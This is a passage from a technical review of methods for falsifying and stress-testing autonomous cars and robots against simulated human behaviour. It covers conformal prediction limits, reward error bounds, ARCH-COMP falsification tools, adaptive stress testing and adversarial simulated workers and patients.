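A conformal limit is also a quantile, but the engineer can define the error so that the quantile is useful to a search. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, score each walk by its largest departure from the prediction at any moment. With a target of 90%, the pedestrian's whole path stays inside a tube around the predicted path in at least 90% of encounters. If an exhaustive search of the tube finds no path that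 leads to a collision, the robot's plan is safe in at least that share of encounters. This holds even if the search favours extreme paths, because the tube includes them.

A reward limit of the same kind would require the largest error over all pairs of drives for each of many drivers, which no finite list of questions can measure.

The miss rate depends heavily on what counts as a miss. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, predicted the positions of 13 body joints at ten moments over the next 0.4 seconds, using a standard set of motion recordings. They set a separate limit for each joint and moment, with a target coverage of 99.99%. Counted separately for each joint and moment, the miss rate was 0.016%, above the 0.01% allowed. But each prediction covers 130 combinations of joint and moment, and 1.3% of predictions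 contained at least one miss.

They also tried a stricter calibration meant to cover all 130 positions at once. It reduced the share of predictions with a miss to 0.046%, still more than four times the target, and made the median region 4.6 times as large. One possible reason is that they calibrated on one person's recordings and tested on another's, so the two sets were exchangeable only if those people moved alike.

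Calibration still helped a great deal. When Thumm and colleagues instead used the predictor's own uncertainty estimates and assumed normally distributed errors, 18% of predictions contained a miss. They also cite an earlier method that calibrated its limits in a neural network's internal coordinates instead of physical space. It covered 79.3% of poses, against a target of 95%.

Thumm and colleagues removed all movements faster than 2 metres per second from the test data, to allow comparison with an industrial standard that assumes no body part moves faster than this. The reported coverage therefore does not apply to sudden lunges, which a falsification search would probably try. They estimated how often a miss does harm by replaying the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot arm. Only 4 of 265 billion placements led to a contact that the safety check had ruled out.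 This estimate assumes that people move near a robot as they do without one.

### When people react to the robot

That assumption is the weak point of conformal limits on human motion. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe the problem as circular. An engineer records people near a robot, computes a limit and gives it to the robot, which then keeps a different distance. People respond to the new distance, so the recordings no longer represent how they will move. New recordings would give a new limit, which would change the robot's behaviour again.

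They demonstrated the effect in a simulation where a pedestrian moves away from a car but the predictor ignores this reaction. The coverage of a limit calibrated once, with a target of 90%, fell to nearly zero. A pedestrian who steps away from the car also leaves the predicted tube, so the low coverage does not mean that the car hit the pedestrian almost every time.

In a second simulation with quadcopters, coverage did not collapse. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other aircraft had trained among agents that all avoided collisions, so a change in one aircraft's policy barely affected them. How far coverage falls therefore depends on how strongly the others react to such a change.

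A limit calibrated once can miss more or less often than allowed. Binny and Dixit simulated agents that steer around one another. With three agents, the limit missed 40.4% of the time, against 10% allowed. With two agents, it missed only 0.3% of the time, against 15% allowed, and was so conservative that the agents sometimes blocked each other. Even with the 40.4% miss rate, only 2.3% of runs ended in a collision, so the miss rate is a poor guide to the crash rate.

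Huang and colleagues found a milder effect in simulated crowds of ten people. Their method guarantees that at least 75% of predictions stay within the limits at all five time steps. Limits calibrated on crowds without a robot covered 85%, while limits that took people's reactions into account covered 93%. When the robot replanned at every step, coverage was 82% and 90%. The higher coverage did not reduce collisions, which were rare with both kinds of limit.

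These studies offer several remedies:

- **Simulating the reaction.** Huang and colleagues have the robot simulate how the crowd would respond to its current plan, recalibrate on the result and plan again. In their tests, the same rule governed both the simulated responses and the crowd itself, which favours the method. They leave tests with real crowds to future work.
- **Repeating the calibration.** Binny and Dixit collect new data after each change to the controller. With three agents, four rounds brought the miss rate down to 11.0%, or to 7.1% when they also retrained the predictor. Without retraining, the limits began to drift again if the rounds continued.
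- **Adding a margin.** Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate how far a change in the car's plan could shift the pedestrian's path, and widen the limit by that amount. This kept coverage at the 90% target in the car simulation. But the calculation needs a cap on how strongly the pedestrian can respond, and for real people somebody has to assume or estimate that cap.

A robot can also adjust its limits as it moves. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, widen the limits when predictions miss too often and tighten them when misses are rare. They tested the method in simulation and on a four-legged robot. Their guarantee caps the share of time steps at which the robot comes too close to someone. It does not require exchangeable data, so it still holds when people react to the robot. The cap is the sum of the target miss rate, the share of steps at which the robot loses track of a person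 or finds no action it can certify as safe, and a term that shrinks very slowly as the robot keeps running.

Wide prediction regions can leave a robot with no permitted path. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) therefore caps the size of its regions, but loses the coverage guarantee by doing so. Its target miss rate is 10%, though the actual rate can temporarily be higher in unfamiliar scenes.

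Guo and colleagues prove a guarantee about a long-run average, which is much weaker than a guarantee for every encounter. With a target miss rate of 10%, the limits could fail in every dangerous encounter if these encounters took up less than a tenth of the robot's time. A falsification search looks for those encounters, so the average cannot serve as its error bound.

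## Search experiments with simulated drivers

Sadigh and colleagues tried their search on two manoeuvres in a car simulator. In one, the self-driving car changes lanes in front of a human driver. In the other, it crosses an intersection that a human driver is also approaching.

### Two manoeuvres and two thresholds

Both cars follow a simple model of motion. Each has a position (x, y), a heading θ and a speed v. In a time step of length dt, these change by

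- x: v cos θ · dt
- y: v sin θ · dt
- θ: v u₁ · dt
- v: (u₂ − αv) · dt

where u₁ is the steering input, u₂ is the acceleration input and α is a friction coefficient. Nothing in these equations makes a tyre lose its grip, so a simulated driver can make a turn that would send a real car into a skid.

The search used Ipopt, an optimisation package that starts from one candidate solution and improves it step by step. Each search took 0.25 seconds on average on an ordinary 2.3 GHz processor.

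| | Lane change | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Driver follows the human model exactly | No collision | No collision |
| Small error bound | Riskier manoeuvre at δ = 0.025 | Cars pass closer at δ = 0.015 |
| Larger error bound | Collision at δ = 0.15 | Collision at δ = 0.05 |
| Estimated violation threshold | 0.11 | 0.025 |

Sadigh and colleagues estimated a bound of δ = 0.1 from people's answers. This bound falls between the two thresholds, so the car passes the lane-change test and fails the intersection test.

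The paper overstates the lane-change result by saying that the car violates its specification for "any model of human" at least 0.11 away from the learned one. The theorem shows only that, for any bound above this threshold, at least one reward function within the bound leads to a collision. A driver who cares far more about keeping her distance than the model predicts could differ from it by much more than 0.11 and never hit anyone.

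Sadigh and colleagues attribute the bumps in the intersection curve to local optima. The car still fails at the intersection, because the search found a collision within the measured bound. But local optima cast doubt on the lane-change result, because the car passes that test only if no collision exists at δ = 0.1. The solver could have missed the same collision at every bound up to 0.11, and the curve would then show no bump. Repeating the search from many starting points would be a quick check, since 1,000 searches at 0.25 seconds each would take about four minutes.

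### Searching by near misses

Ipopt works best when it can calculate how small changes in the driver's actions affect the outcome. This is easy with four short equations and a reward formula, but much harder with a commercial simulator and a controller whose code the tester cannot see. A black-box search only needs to run the simulator and score the result.

Suppose the specification is that two cars always stay more than d metres apart. If D(t) is the distance between them at time t, the robustness value is

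ρ = min over t of (D(t) − d).

Here is an invented run with d = 2.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (metres) | 9.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Distance minus 2 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The smallest margin is 0.6, at the third second, so ρ = 0.6 and the run satisfies the specification.

Suppose the driver behind accelerated at 0.5 metres per second squared in this run. The optimiser next tries 0.6, and ρ falls to 0.4. If that trend continued, ρ would reach zero at an acceleration of 0.8, so the optimiser tries 0.9. This gives a ρ of −0.1, which is a violation. The optimiser used only the three accelerations and their scores, with no information about whether the car braked, swerved or did nothing in response.

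A real search varies more numbers. In the earlier transmission example, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe the throttle by its value at seven moments and the brake by its value at three, and fill in the rest with smooth curves, so the search varies ten numbers. For a human driver within an error bound, the search must also discard any behaviour whose learned reward is too low.

Robustness values can mislead a search when a specification mixes different units. One specification for the same transmission requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car stays below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds. To violate it, the car has to go fast at low engine speed. The robustness value of "if A, then B" is the larger of the negated value of A and the value of B. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,200 and the car at 30. The two numbers are then 200 and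 5, so the robustness value is 200. Raising the car's speed to 34 would bring it closer to a violation, but the robustness value would still be 200.

### How the search methods compare

An annual competition tests falsification tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools against random search. Each team ran its own tool ten times per specification, with at most 1,500 simulations per run.

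In one problem, which resembles traffic, the search controls the throttle and brake of the first of five cars, and a fixed algorithm drives the other four. The table below gives results for this problem and for the transmission, with inputs that change only in steps. The numbers in brackets are the average number of simulations needed in successful runs.

| Specification | Random search | ARIsTEO | CRLFal | ForeSee |
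|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (30.7) | 8 of 10 (472.6) |
| Five cars: gap between the last two never exceeds 40 | 10 of 10 (16.4) | 10 of 10 (8.5) | 10 of 10 (5.1) | 10 of 10 (38.8) |
| Five cars: every gap stays above 7.5 for 50 seconds | 6 of 10 (396.7) | 8 of 10 (231.4) | 10 of 10 (39.8) | 10 of 10 (102.3) |
| Five cars: gap between the last two regularly returns to at least 8 for 5 seconds | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 (43.6) | 8 of 10 (522.8) |

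ARIsTEO fits a fast approximate model to the simulator, searches that model, and checks the results in the original simulator. CRLFal trains a neural network to choose the inputs, rewarding it at each step according to how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. Each CRLFal run was limited to 100 simulations. ForeSee handles specifications with mixed units by scoring some parts numerically and treating the rest as pass or fail.

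Random search works well when violations are common. On the second specification, it needed fewer than half as many simulations as ForeSee. But it found no violations in 15,000 simulations on the first and last specifications.

Khandait and colleagues report that no tool had a clear advantage over all the others, and that some tools need time-consuming tuning for each experiment. The team behind one tool, ATheNA, reverse-engineered every model and wrote a separate scoring formula for each specification, so its results are a poor guide to how the tool would perform on a controller that nobody can inspect.

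FReaK, the strongest tool of 2025, did not enter in 2026. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. FReaK fits a simplified model to a few simulations, calculates which states that model can reach, and solves for the trajectory with the lowest robustness value. It then runs that trajectory in the real simulator. If the specification still holds, FReaK refits the model with the new data and repeats these steps.

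Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model as the search method instead. They gave GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, the specification, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of its last ten attempts, including the moment that determined each robustness value. It came first or tied for first on 14 of 21 specifications against the 2025 entries. On six of them, it found a violation with its first simulation in all ten runs. A numerical optimiser has no information before its first simulation, but a language model can use input names such as "throttle", which is a strong hint about how to break a speed limit.

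The language model did badly on some problems where such hints are less useful. For a neural network that controls the position of a levitating magnet, it found a violation in 1 of 10 runs, with a limit of 100 simulations. Random search found one in all 10 runs and needed 38.6 simulations on average. GLLMPro, another tool based on a language model, had similarly uneven results in the 2026 competition. It found a violation of the transmission's speed limit on the first attempt every time. For a combined requirement on engine speed and car speed, it needed 350.8 simulations on average, against 149.0 for random search.

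These rankings may not hold for human drivers whose behaviour is limited by an error bound. The competition allows any throttle or brake value in a fixed range, so a tool can win by holding the throttle at its maximum. An error bound is meant to exclude such behaviour unless it scores nearly as well as the predicted behaviour under the human model.

The form of the input also affects whether a search finds failures. One specification requires the transmission to stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the part of the competition where participants choose the form of the input, random search found a violation in 1 of 10 runs. When inputs had to change in steps, it found one in all 10, after 20.5 simulations on average. Sudden throttle changes probably cause quick gear changes. Similarly, a tester who lets a simulated driver turn the wheel only gradually excludes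 sudden swerves, regardless of the stated error bound.

When a search finds no violation, a method called Part-X can estimate how much of the search space leads to one, but its results in the competition also give reason for caution. For the last specification in the table, with free-form inputs, Part-X found no violation and put the 95% upper limit on the violating share at zero. ForeSee found violations of the same specification in 8 of 10 runs. For the specification that every gap stays above 7.5, Part-X itself found violations in 9 of 10 runs and still reported an upper limit of zero. A limit of zero therefore does not rule out violations, which may occupy too small a share of the space for the estimate to detect.

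### Looking for the most probable failure

The searches described so far stop at any violation, however strange. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable one. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E.

Here, s is the state of the simulation, E is the set of failure states, and a is whatever the tester controls, such as a pedestrian's acceleration. P is the probability of the whole sequence according to a model of ordinary behaviour.

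Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The car uses a standard formula for following traffic, which they adapted to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. The search controls the acceleration of each pedestrian and the errors in the car's sensors. In the model of ordinary behaviour, a pedestrian on average keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction, and larger accelerations are less likely.

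A learning algorithm runs the simulation many times and tries to maximise a score. The score has three parts:

- At each step before a collision, it loses ln(1 + M), where M measures how unusual the chosen action is.
- A collision ends the run at no further cost.
- A run that ends without a collision loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

The last penalty does much the same job as a robustness value, because it makes a near miss score better than a wide one.

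Koren and colleagues compared two ways of maximising this score. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible action sequences and explores the promising branches. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the actions. Higher scores, which are closer to zero, indicate less unusual behaviour.

| Scenario | Tree search: simulation steps | Tree search: score | Deep learning: simulation steps | Deep learning: score |
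|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 metres from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 metres from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep learning found collisions that were more ordinary than those tree search found in all three scenarios. Some of this advantage arose because tree search never quite reduced sensor errors to zero. Without those errors, tree search would have scored −71, −15 and −104, still worse than deep learning in every scenario.

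The difference in speed is less clear. Koren and colleagues' claim that deep learning needed less than 1% as many simulation steps as tree search holds for the first and third scenarios, but in the second, deep learning needed 43% as many. They also multiplied the tree-search figures by 100 to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search found a collision in the second scenario after about 18,500 steps on average, compared with the 800,000 that deep learning used.

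The score is also only a proxy for probability. It depends on M, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an action lies from the expected one relative to the usual spread. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes M as related to the action's log probability. For the normal distribution in this experiment, the log probability falls by M²/2 while the score falls by ln(1 + M), so the two can rank failures differently. Suppose one pedestrian makes a single violent movement with M = 10 and another makes ten mild ones, each with M = 1. The violent movement lowers the score by 2.4 and the mild ones lower it by 6.9 in total, so the search ranks the violent movement higher. But the violent movement lowers the log probability by 50 and the mild ones lower it by only 5 in total, so the mild sequence is far more probable.

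Even with an exact probability, adaptive stress testing differs from a search within an error bound. If a failure is possible, adaptive stress testing can return it, and the engineer then has to decide whether it is likely enough to matter. With an error bound, the engineer makes that decision before the search, so the search may find no failure. However, a hard limit also excludes failures just beyond it. At δ = 0.1, for example, the search finds no collision in the lane change, although one occurs at 0.11. An engineer can avoid this problem by reporting the violation threshold as well as the verdict.

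### Drivers kept close to recorded traffic

The probability of a failure is only as realistic as the model behind it. Real pedestrians react to cars, and Koren and colleagues leave a more realistic model to future work. One candidate is a *learned traffic model*, typically a neural network trained on recordings of real roads. Given the recent movements of everyone nearby, it estimates the probability of each person's possible next movements. Sampling from it repeatedly produces simulated traffic, in which crashes should be rare.

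To falsify a controller, the engineer changes the behaviour of one simulated driver so that the controller fails more often, while keeping that behaviour close to the traffic model. A common measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If p is the probability of an encounter under the traffic model and q is its probability under the altered driver, the divergence is the average of ln(q/p) over encounters with the altered driver. It is zero if the altered driver behaves exactly as in the traffic model, and grows as the driver does more of what is unlikely under that model.

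A limit on the divergence restricts how often the altered driver can cause a crash. Suppose an ordinary driver crashes with the car in 1 of 10,000 encounters. The altered driver who always crashes, but otherwise stays as close to ordinary as possible, is the ordinary driver with all the safe encounters removed. Each remaining encounter becomes 10,000 times as likely, so the divergence is ln(10,000), about 9.2. With a limit of 1, the altered driver can cause a crash in at most about 15.5% of encounters.

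This makes the crash rates of such experiments hard to interpret. If engineers improve the car until ordinary drivers crash with it in only 1 of 1,000,000 encounters, an altered driver under the same limit of 1 could still cause a crash in up to about 9.5% of encounters. The car has become a hundred times safer in ordinary traffic, but the highest possible crash rate with altered drivers has fallen by less than half. A rate of 10% against altered drivers therefore means little unless the study also gives the limit and the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

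A divergence limit allows any behaviour that is possible under the traffic model, as long as the altered driver does it rarely enough, so it is not an error bound in the earlier sense either. The engineer can rule out particular behaviours by setting a minimum probability. The bound in the lane-change study already has this form. Its human model assumes that probability is proportional to exp(R), so the condition R(u) > R* − 2δ means that a behaviour must be more than exp(−2δ) times as likely as the predicted one, which is 82% at δ = 0.1. The lane-change collision at the threshold is about 80% as likely as the predicted behaviour, and the intersection collision about 95%.

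Taken literally, these percentages would mean that the human model hardly distinguishes a crash from a safe drive. The learned reward may penalise collisions too weakly, or its scale may be unsuitable for calculating probabilities. With a traffic model, the engineer could check this by comparing how often simulated drivers crash with how often drivers crash on real roads.

The percentages also show how strict the bound is if drivers choose at random, with probability proportional to exp(R). If the reward falls off quadratically around the best sequence of actions, the average drive scores below the best by half the number of choices the driver makes. Choosing steering and acceleration at each of five steps makes ten choices, so the average shortfall is 5, while the bound allows only 0.2 at δ = 0.1. Almost every drive sampled from the model would fall outside the bound. The bound describes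 drivers who choose the best action for slightly different preferences, and it leaves out the ordinary variation from one drive to the next.

A simulated driver can stay close to a traffic model and still behave unrealistically. The model learns from recordings that contain few near-collisions, and a search for crashes will tend to exploit any dangerous behaviour whose probability the model overestimates. The model's own probabilities cannot be used to detect this problem, because the search has already favoured behaviours that the model rates as likely. A fairer check compares the altered driver's speeds, accelerations and following distances with recordings not used in training. It should focus on the seconds before the crash, because a single impossible swerve is easy to miss in an hour of otherwise normal driving.

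### Could another planner have avoided the crash?

A realistic crash may still reveal nothing about the car. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for the collisions in their first and third scenarios. In the first, she turns towards the car after stepping into the road. They conclude that these collisions don't show the car's designers what to improve.

In the second scenario, they blame the car. The pedestrian does almost nothing unusual, which is why the deep-learning score is so close to zero. She walks towards the road at a steady 1.4 metres per second, and the car does not respond to her until she steps off the kerb.

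A rough calculation shows why that is too late. It assumes a lane 3.7 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of it, and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. The pedestrian needs about 0.7 seconds to get from the kerb to the car's path. In that time the car covers 7.6 metres, but it needs 8.9 metres to stop. If the car had responded when she was still 4 metres from the lane's centre, it would have had 2.2 seconds and almost 25 metres in which to stop. Koren and colleagues recommend extending the car's view beyond the kerb.

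They also suggest restricting the search to collisions the car is responsible for. This requires a formal definition of responsibility for every road situation, which they leave to future work.

Another approach is to hold the falsifying behaviour fixed and search over the car's actions instead. If no sequence of actions prevents the collision, no planner could have prevented it from that starting point. If some sequence does, a planner still might not have been able to prevent it, because the search uses the person's future movements, which aren't available to a planner on the road. The person might also have responded differently if the car had acted differently.

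Sadigh and colleagues do not report checking whether the car could have avoided the collisions in their two manoeuvres. It probably could have, by staying in its lane or waiting at the intersection. But a car that always waits would never complete its manoeuvre, so the specification must also require progress, for example by setting a deadline.

Checking one behaviour at a time can hide conflicts between behaviours. For example, braking may avoid a driver who speeds up, while accelerating avoids one who slows down, and the car may have to choose before it can tell which driver it faces. Sadigh writes in her thesis that falsification is not enough for designing safe controllers, and a later chapter describes a method that handles several behaviours together. The computer proposes a plan, searches for the behaviour that gives the plan its lowest robustness value, and adds that behaviour to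 a list. The next plan must satisfy the specification against every behaviour on the list. If no such plan exists, no plan fixed in advance can meet the specification, although a planner that reacts during the encounter might still succeed.

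## Search experiments with simulated workers and patients

A factory worker can do the steps of a job in the wrong order, skip a step, or put a part down before the robot has moved away, whereas a driver can only steer, accelerate and brake. In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) searched for dangerous mistakes of this kind in a simulated workplace.

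The robots in this study are pre-programmed, and the normal workflow is given in advance rather than learned from data, so the study does not test a learned controller. But it does address how to limit behaviour that consists of both separate steps and continuous movements, a problem that also arises for learned controllers.

### Counting a worker's mistakes

In the simulation, a worker brings parts to a robot arm, and a driverless vehicle takes the finished ones away. Each cycle has six steps: she walks to the storage station, picks up a part, waits for the vehicle to pass, walks back, puts the part down and waits for the vehicle to return. At each step she could do any of four things (walk, pick up, wait or put down), which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. The search also varies her walking speed and the two coordinates of the spot where she puts the part. Testing every sequence with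 only five values for each of these three numbers would take 512,000 simulations.

Workflow rules remove most of the sequences. For example, the worker cannot put down a part she has not picked up. The rules leave 266 sequences, or 6.5% of the total.

Huck and colleagues then rank these sequences by *error distance*, the smallest number of basic mistakes needed to turn the normal sequence into the given one. They count four kinds of mistake.

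| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Insertion | She waits before picking up the part |
| Omission | She does not wait for the vehicle to pass |
| Substitution | She waits instead of putting the part down |
| Swap of two neighbouring steps | She waits for the vehicle to return, then puts the part down |

They expect most real errors to be within a few mistakes of the normal sequence, so the search tries those sequences first. A cap on the error distance would serve as an error bound for this kind of behaviour.

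The fixed sequence length may distort the ranking. Every sequence must have six steps, so omitting a step adds an arbitrary one at the end, and inserting a step pushes the last one out. The definition counts each of these as a single mistake. But Huck and colleagues calculate the distance with an existing algorithm for comparing strings of letters, and the usual version would typically count two, because it treats the change at the end as a second mistake. Unless they corrected for this, their search ranks a worker who skips a wait as further from normal than one who swaps two steps, even though skipping a wait seems at least as likely in practice.

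### Scoring the danger

To guide the search, Huck and colleagues calculate a risk score r at each moment:

- r = 0 if the robot is moving slower than a set speed, typically 250 millimetres per second
- r = exp(−d) if it is moving faster and is a distance d from the worker
- r = 1 + F/F_max if it is moving faster and touches her, where F is the estimated force and F_max is the limit for that part of the body in an industrial standard

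A run's score is the highest value of r during the run. A near miss scores less than 1 and a contact at least 1. In the experiment, a run violates the specification if its score exceeds 1.7, meaning a contact with more than 70% of the permitted force, so 1.7 minus the score is a robustness value.

This score uses only the smallest distance, so it is the same whether the worker is watching the robot or looking away. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) describes a more detailed indicator that combines the robot's speed, the distances between all of a person's limbs and all parts of the robot, and the direction of the person's head. In its comparison of a dangerous and a harmless handover, the person stood much closer to the robot in the dangerous one, and the robot's speed did not explain the difference.

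The search by Huck and colleagues has two stages. The first simulates sequences in order of error distance, with the walking speed and the part's position at their normal values. This stage could use up to 60% of the simulations. The second takes sequences that scored high without violating the specification and adjusts the three numbers to raise the risk further. It uses the Nelder–Mead method, which compares the scores of nearby settings and moves towards the more dangerous ones.

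Huck and colleagues compared two versions of the second stage with a random search, running each method ten times.

| Method | Hazardous sequences found in 500 simulations | Average error distance | Hazardous sequences found in 300 simulations | Average error distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 26.7 | 3.1 | 17.2 | 3.0 |
| Riskiest sequence first | 34.0 | 3.2 | 16.9 | 2.6 |
| Random choice, weighted by risk | 23.7 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 2.7 |

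Taking the riskiest sequence first worked best with 500 simulations. With 300, it found no more hazards than random search, but its results varied less, ranging from 14 to 19 per run compared with 9 to 24 for random search. The weighted version did worst because it used simulations on low-risk sequences.

With 300 simulations, the hazards found by the risk-ordered search were also closer to the normal workflow, but the design of the search largely guarantees this. Its first stage had 180 simulations, so it tried only the 180 sequences with the smallest error distances and could not find a hazard in the other 86. With 500 simulations, the first stage covered all 266 sequences, so the order made no difference, and the average distance was about the same as for random search.

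The table counts sequences rather than faults. Many of the 34 sequences probably expose the same flaw, because Huck and colleagues deliberately built in flaws that let both the arm and the vehicle injure the worker. An average error distance of about three is also a lot of mistakes for a six-step job. Huck and colleagues report only averages, but an engineer would find the violation threshold more useful, which is the smallest error distance at which any hazard appears.

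They did not compare the search with an exhaustive one because that would take too much computing time. Trying all 266 sequences with five values for each of the three numbers would require 33,250 simulations. The simulated worker always follows the expected path between stations, so the search cannot find hazards that occur only when she leaves that path.

### Workers who move freely

In two other studies, the same researchers dropped the workflow and let the search control the worker's body. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) uses a version of adaptive stress testing without the part of the score that favours probable actions, in order to find hazards however unlikely they are.

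Their simulated worker chooses among 30 combinations of walking and leaning every 0.2 seconds, so there are about 656 billion possible sequences of eight choices. The researchers planted one flaw in each of three versions of a robot cell, for example by removing part of a fence. With up to 200 attempts per run, two versions of tree search found the flaw in 28 and 29 of 30 runs, while random search found it in 14.

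*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) extended the method to six workplaces, designed by people who had not helped to develop the method so that the flaws would not be too easy for it to find. Each search had ten runs of up to 320 attempts per workplace. The table gives the average number of attempts, with the number of runs that missed the flaw in brackets.

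| Planted flaw | Tree search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| An opening in a barrier is too close to the robot | 16.3 (0) | 37.4 (0) |
| A sensor mat does not cover the sides of the cell | 131.6 (1) | 203.4 (4) |
| A speed limit protects the arms but not the head | 83.1 (0) | 115.8 (1) |
| The robot swings out too close to a light curtain | 14.9 (0) | 28.5 (0) |
| A scanner stops only one of two robots | 69.4 (0) | 174.3 (2) |
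| A speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 24.6 (0) | 71.1 (0) |

The number of attempts varied greatly between runs. In each of the first four workplaces, the gap between the two methods was less than twice its standard error, so any one of these gaps could be due to chance. But tree search was faster in all six workplaces. If the methods were equally good, the same one would be faster in all six only about 3% of the time.

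Tree search missed the sensor-mat flaw once because it got stuck in a local optimum. It had found a way for the simulated worker to reach around the fence and touch the robot, but the force there stayed below the limit. This behaviour scored well, so the search kept returning to it and never found the more forceful collision nearby.

Neither study limits how strangely the worker may behave. Searching without limits makes sense for a robot behind a fence, though not for a car, because the fence is supposed to stop even someone who tries to reach the moving robot. Huck and colleagues still leave it to an engineer to decide whether each hazard is realistic. For example, their estimate of the collision force ignores the direction of movement, so a collision can be counted as dangerous even when the robot is moving away from the worker.

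### A patient who stays close to a reference

In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) studied a robot arm that scratches an itch for a seated person. The robot's controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Their search method, RIGID, looks for human movements that make the robot fail but still resemble those of a reference person.

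A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let π_R be the robot's policy, π_H the reference person's policy, and π the policy of the simulated person who is trying to make the robot fail, known as the adversary. R(π_R, π) is the average reward when the robot works with that person. The search problem is to

minimise R(π_R, π), subject to D(π ‖ π_H) ≤ k.

D is the adversary's divergence from the reference, and k is the limit on it. He and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence, which weights large departures more heavily than the Kullback–Leibler divergence used with traffic models.

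It is hard to choose k, because nobody knows what a given divergence looks like in the movement of an arm. He and colleagues therefore replace the limit with a penalty and

maximise −R(π_R, π) − λ · D(π ‖ π_H).

If λ is zero, the adversary optimises only for making the robot fail, and if λ is very large, it behaves like the reference. Trying many values of λ gives a range of adversaries, from blatantly harmful to nearly normal.

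Each value of λ requires training a new adversary. Behaviour sometimes changes abruptly between two values, so RIGID adds values where naturalness jumps the most. To assess one robot, He and colleagues trained 54 adversaries, which took 648 processor-core hours. The lane-change search needed far less computation because RIGID trains simulated people who react to the robot throughout the session.

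### How the classifier judges naturalness

RIGID uses a classifier to estimate the divergence between two neural networks, because that divergence has no simple formula. The classifier learns to output −1 for the reference person's movements and +1 for the adversary's, while the adversary learns to avoid movements that the classifier can identify as its own. The adversary's naturalness is the share of its movements that the classifier attributes to the reference person by giving an output below zero.

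A short calculation shows how lenient this test is. Suppose that a movement has probability p under the reference and q under the adversary. He and colleagues weight the classifier's errors on reference movements four times as heavily as its errors on adversarial ones, to keep the training stable. The ideal output then minimises

4p(D + 1)² + q(D − 1)²,

where D now stands for the classifier's output. The solution is D = (q − 4p)/(q + 4p), which is negative when q is less than 4p. An ideal classifier would therefore call a movement natural unless it was at least four times as likely under the adversary as under the reference. A different weight would change the naturalness scores even if nobody moved differently.

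He and colleagues plot each adversary by its naturalness and by how badly the robot does, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1. They then join the outermost points to form a curve. A robust robot does badly only with people who behave very unnaturally, so its curve drops quickly and the area under it is small.

Both scores are averages, so a point in the middle of the plot can be misleading. Suppose a simulated person moves normally in half of her sessions and thrashes in the other half. Her naturalness and harm could both be about 0.5 even if the robot never failed in a normal session. An engineer has to look at individual failures to see whether the harmful movements are natural.

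### Scratching an itch

In the experiment, the itch is on the forearm or the upper arm, and only the person knows where. A session lasts about 15 seconds. The robot succeeds if it keeps meaningful contact with the itchy spot for a quarter of that time, and it loses reward for touching the person anywhere else.

The reference person is a simulated one whom He and colleagues trained together with a robot to earn as much reward as possible. They then froze her policy and trained a new robot to assist her. The new robot succeeded almost every time. The classifier's reference data consisted of 40 sessions between her and the new robot, ten minutes in total.

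RIGID found many failures with naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8. He et al. then tested whether people could find worse ones. Eight novices watched successful sessions, were told to move similarly but in their own way, and then used the robot in virtual reality. One of the researchers also tried to make the robot fail. The study used two robots, trained identically except for the random seed. At any given level of naturalness, RIGID's adversaries caused more harm than the novices or the researcher did.

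He and colleagues call the curve exhaustive on this evidence, but results from nine people cannot rule out worse behaviour. One of their own experiments also suggests that the curve is not exhaustive. When they replaced the classifier with a different measure of divergence, the search did worse in some cases but found failures that the original had missed.

They also say the curve predicts how robots will perform in use. The researcher found one robot easier to make fail, because simply extending an arm sent it into an unstable rotation, and that robot had the larger area under its curve. This result is encouraging, but it rests on one person's impression of two robots.

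In another study, 15 novices compared movements from RIGID with movements from the virtual-reality users that had similar naturalness scores. They saw no large difference in how closely the two resembled the reference. However, they judged single snapshots, and the classifier also assesses each moment separately, so both could miss an odd sequence of ordinary poses.

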